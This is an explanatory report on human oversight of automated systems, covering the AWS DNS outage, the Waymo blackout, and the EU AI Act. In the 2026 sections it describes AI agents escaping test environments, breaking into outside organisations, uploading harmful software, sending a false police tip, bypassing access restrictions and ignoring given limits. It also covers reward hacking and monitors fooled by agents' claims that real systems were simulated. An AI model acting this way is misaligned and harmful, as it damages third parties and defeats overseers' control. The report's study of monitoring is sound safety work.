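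It takes a long time to plant enough faults to estimate how often a manager catches them. At one false draft a week, reaching 20 would take about five months, and if the manager caught ten of them, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 28 to 72 per cent. More frequent tests would give a better estimate but take more of the manager's time. The 1992 experiment also suggests that planting more faults at a steady rate may not make people more alert, and that varying the rate might work better. Nobody has yet shown that it does for people who supervise agents.

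**Independent cross-checks** would have had the best chance of preventing the grounding. The NTSB found that it might not have happened if the autopilot had compared GPS with Loran-C and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. The alarm could not have been set to go off at a difference of 200 metres, because the two systems normally differed by up to a mile near Bermuda. But the ship drifted off course by an average of half a mile an hour, so even a limit of 1.5 miles would have set off the alarm after about three hours, leaving some 30 hours to correct the course.

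The comparison has to use a source that doesn't share the fault. The autopilot's alarm compared two positions calculated from the same inputs, so it protected against very little. An assistant that checks a delivery date by rereading its own summary of a supplier's email has the same weakness. Checking the date against the original order might catch the mistake.

Even a good cross-check can be switched off or set wrongly, as when someone left the depth alarm at zero. The NTSB wanted critical alarms to keep sounding until a person silences them, and manufacturers and shipowners to analyze how each part of the system could fail. Someone also has to test the alarms more than once. The navigator checked the equipment in the half hour before departure and found it in perfect order, but the cable came loose less than an hour after the ship sailed.

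## A cloud outage and a blackout: when automation needs people at once

The officers on the *Royal Majesty* could have corrected the ship's course but didn't know anything was wrong. In two failures in late 2025, people soon knew about the trouble but had difficulty stepping in. One began with a program that manages network addresses at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. The other began with a power cut in San Francisco that left driverless taxis waiting at dark traffic lights.

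### Two programs and an empty address

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, customers could no longer connect to DynamoDB, an AWS database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, so they began to fail too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to ordinary automation, not AI, that keeps DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS) up to date. DNS translates names into the numerical addresses of machines.

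DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS entries, which must change whenever machines fail or AWS adds capacity. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, listing the machines that should receive traffic and the share each should get. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so updates continue if one copy stops.

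That night two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and started updating the entries, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Another Enactor took one of them and quickly applied it to every entry.
3. The slow Enactor reached the main entry for Northern Virginia and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
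4. The fast Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This deleted the old plan that had just come into use, and the main entry lost all its addresses.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate programs happen to act in a certain order. The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor acted on the result.

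The software could not repair the damage because deleting the active plan had left the records in an inconsistent state, which stopped every Enactor from applying another plan. Running three Enactors protects against the loss of one, but all three depended on the same records. A rule against deleting a plan in use would probably have left DynamoDB with an outdated list of machines until the next update, which is much better than an empty list.

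### Why recovery took another twelve hours

AWS engineers started work immediately and identified the DNS fault within 50 minutes. They had repaired it and restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m., less than a fifth of the way through the disruption, which lasted until 2:20 p.m.

| Time on 20 October | What the engineers did |
|---|---|
| 12:38 a.m. | Identified DynamoDB's DNS records as the source |
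| 1:15 a.m. | Reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed for the recovery |
| 2:25 a.m. | Finished restoring the addresses |
| 4:14 a.m. | Limited incoming work and began restarting the programs that manage servers |
| 9:36 a.m. | Switched off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 11:23 a.m. | Began lifting the limits on incoming work |
| 2:09 p.m. | Switched automatic failover back on |

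The longest delay came from EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A management program has to check in with each physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and EC2 can't start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease. The check-ins rely on DynamoDB, so leases ran out across the region while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the program tried to renew all the leases, but there were so many that renewals timed out before it could complete them. Each failure added another attempt to the queue, so the program stayed fully busy without making progress.

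AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several fixes, working carefully because a mistake could have made things worse. Restarting some of the management machines finally emptied their queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

New virtual servers could now start, but another program had fallen behind in sending them their network settings. Until the settings arrived, health checks sometimes failed on load balancers (machines that spread traffic over others) that were working properly. The checks removed these machines from service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. This extra work slowed the checks and triggered automatic failover, which takes a whole group of machines out of use when it seems unhealthy, so customers lost capacity they needed. AWS's monitoring had detected the trouble at 6:52 a.m., nearly three hours before engineers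 turned off automatic failover.

Customers had trouble reporting their problems. The AWS support site moved to another region as planned, but a program that supplies account details sent it invalid data. As a result, the site locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to work without this program if it stopped responding, but not if its responses were wrong. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot had the same design flaw, since its maker expected a failed GPS receiver to stop sending positions.

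### The taxis at the dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car could also ask remote staff to confirm it was safe to cross, and these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

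In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported no notable difficulty in the first hours after the lights began to fail at noon. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Cars that had sent requests waited for a response, some of them at junctions. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

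Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates how often cars waited for confirmation. It also doesn't show how long each stop lasted. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars.

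*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers, who were handling about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual that day, made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

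SFMTA acknowledges that it's hard to separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut. But most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension meant that cars took no new passengers, but it didn't help cars already stuck at junctions.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

Waymo's remote staff can't steer or brake its driverless taxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they don't watch the cars continuously either. They respond to requests from the cars' software, which decides whether to use their answers. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars.

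According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, staff may check whether a car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. They normally answer within seconds, but the car has usually resolved the question by then. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. It also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, though nobody had used it outside training when Waymo wrote the letter.

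So after most requests, the car can act before anyone answers. But a car that had asked for confirmation at a dark signal waited for a person, which means Waymo had put a human in the loop for that decision.

The staff's "advice" can also lead a car to break the law. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on wrong information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Staff who hurry through a backlog could make more such mistakes.

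At a hearing in March 2026, city supervisors objected that about half of the staff work in the Philippines. The distance probably made little difference to the backlog, because a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel between a car and the staff abroad, while a car waits several minutes for someone to become free. The ratio of 43 cars to one person is hard to judge because all seven companies that the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

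### Twenty helpers and 800 requests

Staffing that looks generous on an ordinary day can fail when every car needs help for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,000 cars each need one minute of help every ten hours. Ten hours is 600 minutes, so on average 3,000 ÷ 600 = 5 helpers are busy. The company employs 20 to be safe. If the cars need help independently of one another, the chance that more than 20 need it at any given moment is less than one in ten million.

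Then the power fails, and 800 cars send requests for help within ten minutes. Handling them takes 800 minutes of work, or 40 minutes for 20 helpers. If the requests arrive evenly and staff answer them in order, the average car waits about 15 minutes and the last one about 30. The calculation for an ordinary day assumes that requests are unrelated, but a blackout makes them arrive together.

| Response to the surge | Requests in ten minutes | Helpers | Time to clear them | Wait for the last car |
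|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 800 | 20 | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Twice as many helpers | 800 | 40 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Four times as many helpers | 800 | 80 | 10 minutes | About 1 minute |
| Cars ask a quarter as often | 200 | 20 | 10 minutes | About 1 minute |

Reducing requests from the cars achieves as much here as hiring 60 more people who would have almost nothing to do on most days. Waymo has mainly described changes of this kind. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context so they make fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals also sets off an internal alert. Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents too, but its representative couldn't tell the supervisors how many people it had added.

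Fewer requests also mean fewer checks by people. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was young, and in its letter to the senator it didn't report how often an answer changed what a car did. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much safety the confirmations added or how much Waymo loses by reducing them.

The illustration is only a rough guide to what happened that evening. Seventy people could clear 800 one-minute requests in about 11 minutes, but Waymo's backlog seems to have lasted much longer. Its requests may have taken more than a minute each, or the same cars may have sent new ones at the next dark junction. Some staff were presumably busy with other cities. Stopped cars also add to congestion, which can cause more stops, so the backlog may have partly caused its own growth, as the queue of expired server leases did at AWS.

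### A safe place to wait and someone to stop the system

A system that needs help has to do something until help arrives. If a mail assistant's request expires overnight, the draft stays unsent and little is lost. Virtual servers already running when the AWS outage began kept running throughout, and a cooling plant can return to its old rules within minutes. But a car that waits at a junction may block an ambulance, even if it is safe itself.

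Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, requires them to stay safe if remote staff don't respond for any reason, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo's cars also look for a safe place to stop if they can't keep a stable connection with the staff. That may not have helped at the dark traffic signals, where the connection could have been working while all the staff were busy. A time limit on the wait would cover both lost connections and busy staff, provided the car can find somewhere to pull over without help.

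Even this is harder with a whole fleet. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff might have had to move certain cars before others. A system that treats each car's request separately can't easily work out which car to move first.

Someone also needs the authority to switch the automation off and some idea of when to do so. AWS engineers turned off automatic failover while it was doing harm. Afterwards the company disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault, even though it considers such automation crucial for keeping addresses current.

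Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service after the requests surged. Its representatives told the supervisors that it didn't cancel trips immediately because it tries to get passengers to their destinations, and that the power company's repair estimates had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. These are understandable reasons to wait. But stranded cars can accumulate quickly while managers wait for power, so it would help to decide beforehand how long a backlog they will tolerate. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

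People at the scene had much less authority over the cars than Waymo did. Firefighters first try to direct a car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's intercom. If remote staff can't move it, the company may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. SFMTA says first responders moved at least four cars during the blackout, while Waymo knows of two. One of the cars blocked the way to a fire even though the city had twice messaged driverless-car companies to avoid the area. City agencies want such messages to go directly into Waymo's software, but at the hearing the company would not commit to this.

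### Practising the recovery

A manual procedure is useful only if people can carry it out while other things are broken. During the outage, AWS engineers had to repair some of their own tools before they could continue, and work out how to restore the server leases. AWS is now building tests that run the lease recovery, so that engineers can find faults in it before they need it again. It is also changing some of its systems to accept less work when their queues are long.

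San Francisco wants something similar for driverless cars. SFMTA asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to test those plans with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, if requested, on the road. An earlier emergency showed the need for tests. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Waymo had a hotline on both occasions, but it hadn't made sure that someone could answer when many people called at once.

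From 1 July 2026, a California law requires operators of driverless cars to staff a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. The rule will shorten hold times if companies have enough staff to handle many calls at once, but it does not guarantee that the person who answers can move the car.

### AI agents that repair cloud systems

Cloud companies now offer AI agents for the kind of work that engineers did by hand in October. Amazon (2025) presents its AWS DevOps Agent as an "on-call operational team". During an outage, an agent can read logs and try remedies faster than an engineer who has just woken up, but it can also do damage faster.

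Agents already act on live cloud systems both with and without approval, as an incident at AWS in December 2025 shows. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make some changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and service was interrupted for 13 hours. An AWS spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that one cost-management feature had been interrupted.

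Amazon told the *Financial Times* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the incident affected one service in one region and that no customers enquired about it. Four people who knew of the incident gave the newspaper a different emphasis. The *Financial Times* also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon AI tool. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS.

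Both explanations of the Kiro incident can be true. The access rights explain how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer with the same rights might have tried a smaller repair first, although people delete live systems by mistake too. Amazon says it has not seen evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. One incident can't show whether they are, and the public accounts don't include the agent's record of what it did.

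Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems. This makes it less likely that one engineer's excessive rights will let an agent act unchecked, but the review takes time, and the reviewer may be busy with other repairs during an outage. The company could reduce the delay by letting an agent restart a single machine without review, while requiring review before it deletes anything. Engineers would still have to choose the permitted actions carefully, because the October outage began when a routine clean-up deleted a plan that was still in use.

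## AI agents in 2026 that reached outside systems before anyone noticed

AWS and Waymo soon knew that something had gone wrong, but in 2026 several AI companies learned weeks or months late that their agents had reached other organisations' systems without permission. These cases came mostly from tests and training runs that the companies had left unattended, not from consumer products such as Dots or Claude Duet. In many of the tests, developers had switched off their products' usual safeguards to measure what a model could do without them. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often a personal assistant misbehaves, though they do show how long detection can take.

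### Who found out, and when

The best-known case became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, disclosed a break-in. Four days later, OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, which had escaped a closed test environment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

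OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to find secret information on another machine in a fictional scenario. In September Anthropic reported a fourth break-in, from January.

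In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added cases that the company considers much less severe, some of them on government websites. Anthropic did not name the sites, but two agencies described what happened. Philadelphia police said a Claude model had sent them a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

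| Case | When it happened | When the developer learned | Who noticed first | When it was disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: break-in during a test | January | August | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | 9 September |
| Anthropic: three more break-ins during tests | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| Google: breaches | May | | | Confirmed about 19 September |
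| Anthropic: visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | Anthropic | 8 October to the State Department, 9 October to the public |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | | 10 September to the Australian government |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic | 9 October |

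OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack a week after it ended. The delay was between six and eleven weeks for the Medicare portal, ten weeks for the police tip, and about seven months for the January break-in.

The affected organisations found out later than the developer, because the developer had to tell them. Anthropic did this three days after it found the July cases, although it could not reach one of the three organisations at first. The Philadelphia police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the false tip unacceptable. Nearly all of that delay occurred before Anthropic knew about the tip.

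On 9 October the White House told AI companies that they must report such incidents immediately, though Curi and colleagues note that it named no penalties. A duty to report can shorten only the delay between a company discovering an incident and reporting it.

The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an independent laboratory, recorded a failed attack on a US Education Department website by agents, presumably OpenAI's. OpenAI has said that its agents also interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

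### Why the delays were so long

Anthropic began its search on 23 July and found the three break-ins by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the company could have found it about three months sooner if it had looked. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The order of events supports this criticism. OpenAI traced the attack after Hugging Face disclosed it, and Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. If Hugging Face had missed the intruders, several of the incidents in the table might still be undiscovered.

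Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Random sampling is a bad way to find a few serious mistakes. The three break-ins found in July involved six runs out of 141,006. A random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them, and a 10 per cent sample a 47 per cent chance. To be 95 per cent sure of including at least one, Anthropic would have had to review about 39 per cent of the runs.

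Searching every transcript is also difficult. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set that also involved internet access and contained the January break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. Claude found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe or worse. The police tip and the visa applications came to light only later in September, perhaps because the search had focused on more serious harm.

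Outside filters reacted to two of the cases long before Anthropic did. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to PyPI, a public registry of Python programs. The registry's automatic security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. In the other case, the Philadelphia police site marked the false tip as spam, so nobody forwarded it to the department's crime centre, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Both filters limited the damage, but the people running the agents did not hear about it from them.

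After the October disclosure, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an "emergency brake" that would let an authorised person stop a model in the middle of a task, according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*. The runs behind Anthropic's four break-ins each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time to use such a brake, but nobody knew there was anything to stop. Even a person who checked every few hours could easily have missed the one hour when the harmful software was online.

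The table is probably a poor guide to delays in general. It includes only the incidents that somebody found, and Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that AI companies have had others. On the other hand, a company that searches old records for the first time will find old incidents, so its later delays should be shorter even if its monitoring has improved only a little.

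### Tasks without limits

Like the cooling software, these agents stayed within only the limits that someone had written down. The prompts for Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises included the statement that Claude had no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack, so when that statement proved wrong, no written limit remained. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is an instruction, so it still applies if someone has set up the test badly.

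A list of forbidden actions can have gaps too. The model that sent the false tip was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting a form. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was making up sample content, not trying to deceive anyone.

In other cases, agents crossed limits they had been given. In one test, a model was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real one.

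Instructions can also conflict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public benchmark for training small language models quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour getting past a restriction on outside access to post there. OpenAI quickly noticed and closed the submission, but it could not undo the disclosure because other participants had already seen the method, and several later records cite it.

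In all these cases, the operators wanted a fair measure of ability or a finished piece of work, but the agents had only a score to earn or a task to complete. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the OpenAI and Anthropic models stayed focused on their assigned tests and did not pursue goals of their own. That is reassuring about the models' aims, but they still caused harm. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

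Agents are more likely to reach outside systems when an exercise has no permitted solution. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline, so it now asks testers to confirm beforehand that each exercise can be solved.

Training may also contribute. Models learn in practice environments that reward them for completing tasks. Some of these environments have flaws that let a model collect the reward without doing the work, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with such flaws. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that bad training environments can produce this behaviour, but not that they caused the real break-ins.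 Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's faulty reasoning and found no single root cause.

### What the agents wrote about their own actions

Anthropic's July report described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the real systems as part of a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

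Its researchers had by then rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The reruns also weakened the most hopeful finding in the July report. An internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, which Anthropic took as a possible sign that newer models behave better. In most of the reruns, the model continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

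The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames badly controlled testing arrangements rather than models "escaping". This explanation fits Anthropic's four break-ins up to a point, since they all happened in tests built by the same partner and through a connection that should have been closed. But an open connection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had recognised a real company. The explanation also doesn't fit the Hugging Face case, where the agents broke out of a closed environment.

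### What the developers changed

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had paused internal access to its long-running model after the model got around restrictions during staff use. It restored limited access after adding new safeguards. The main one is a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result. For example, a mail assistant that must ask before any payment above $200 could pay the same supplier $150 ten times without asking. A check on single payments would allow all ten, but a monitor that examined the sequence could detect the $1,500 total.

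OpenAI's monitor can pause the session and alert the user when it finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The user then decides whether to let the work continue. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained them to remember better.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its search began. It kept external tests of unreleased models on hold for longer than internal ones and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed both kinds of test and most training. It added a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious ones, to detect attempts to leave a test environment. If the classifier flags an action in a test, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so the agent can't do more damage if the person responds late. Ending the task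 is sensible in a test, which someone can run again, but it would cause problems for an agent halfway through a company's payroll.

Outside testers now have to follow similar rules. Their test environments should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. In October, Anthropic cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. Removing access protects outside systems even if nobody is watching, but it makes the tests less like real use.

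Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies slowed some releases and paused some training, but neither stopped altogether. Later in September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed government websites.

### Evidence that the monitoring works

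OpenAI tested its monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before and missed only low-severity ones, but it gave no figures. The model did not always repeat the original behaviour in a replay.

The severity ratings are also questionable. One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every process that the model was allowed to stop on a machine. The command did no damage because it timed out. Judged by what the model tried to do, the miss was more serious than its rating suggests.

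OpenAI published these results on 20 July and said it had seen no serious circumvention since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. The attack on Hugging Face took place during those weeks. OpenAI's statement could still be accurate, because the monitoring described in the post covered internal use by staff, while the attack came from an evaluation. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it acknowledged that this work had also missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

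Anthropic published more detail about its monitors, which it tested on the known incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The check used in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main break-ins. Other monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning described everything as a simulation, and the monitors treated this as evidence that nobody was being harmed. A supervisor who reads an agent's explanation instead of checking what it did could make the same mistake.

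These results are encouraging for the live monitors, but the company tested them on incidents it had already studied, and a new kind of fault would be a harder test. False alarms also matter, because a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless runs in Anthropic's July search would raise about 1,410 of them alongside the six real alarms. In Anthropic's training environments, human reviewers have sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use. OpenAI says it made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since.

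The models seem to have improved. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the rate against real systems could be lower. Even so, a rate of roughly 30 per cent is far too high to rely on the model alone.

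These cases don't show whether detection delays have become shorter. Anthropic found the August visa applications within about two months and the January break-in after seven, but any August action known by September must have been found quickly. A developer could measure the delay directly by planting harmless faults in a few runs and recording how long the people on duty take to hear about them.

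## The EU's human oversight rule and the proposals that go beyond it

AI companies have so far mostly decided for themselves how closely people watch their agents. The European Union's AI Act will legally require human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 lists what the people responsible for such a system must be able to understand, notice, override and stop.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but Article 14 does not apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.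 Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, but they chose fixed dates, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

Outside the public sector, a system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. This exemption is hard to apply to an always-on agent, whose maker may replace the language model every few months. The exemption will end at the next model update if a new model counts as a significant change, but otherwise it could last for years.

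### What an overseer must be able to do

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the European Commission's official online copy with the July amendments, *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

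The article then lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Human job |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour | Monitoring |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Validation |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Validation |
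| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Validation and intervention |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Intervention |

None of the five clauses covers setting goals or limits. Clause (b) names automation bias, especially for systems that advise people on decisions, but requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Training and instructions don't reliably prevent automation bias, so an overseer could meet this requirement and still accept wrong output.

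A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control. No other part of Article 14 requires people to approve a result before anyone acts on it.

Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Anthropic found its January break-in about seven months later, so a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence by then.

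The amendment relaxed a broader duty on companies to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Companies now have to take measures to support that understanding, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged, so deployers of high-risk systems will probably still need competent overseers.

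### Which ambient systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is on a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidance on these categories, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission has yet to publish separate guidance on how to meet the requirements. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already produced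 advice on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*, based on the Act's 2024 text.

The table applies the list and the draft to some ambient systems. Only the first two rows come from the Commission's own examples.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that ranks job applicants | Yes | The ranking influences who gets the job |
| Agent that only schedules interviews | No | It performs a narrow procedural task |
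| Assistant that answers office mail | Probably not | Answering mail is not on the list |
| AI that reduces a cooling plant's energy use | Probably not | The amended definition of a safety component leaves out systems that only optimise performance |
| Ambient scribe | Unclear | It depends partly on whether the scribe is a medical device that needs outside assessment |

Adding human approval does not change an AI system's risk category because, as the European Commission explains, it does not change the system's purpose. A tool that ranks CVs is high-risk even if recruiters can override every ranking. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system performs a minor task, such as preparing material for a person's assessment. Such a system can be exempt from the high-risk rules, but not if it profiles people.

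Providers can't avoid the rules by splitting an agent into components. The Commission would assess components that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, and it specifically includes AI agents in this rule. For example, one component might copy CVs into a searchable database, another might rank the applicants and a third might schedule interviews. The first and third might be exempt if they were separate products, but here the Commission would assess all three together.

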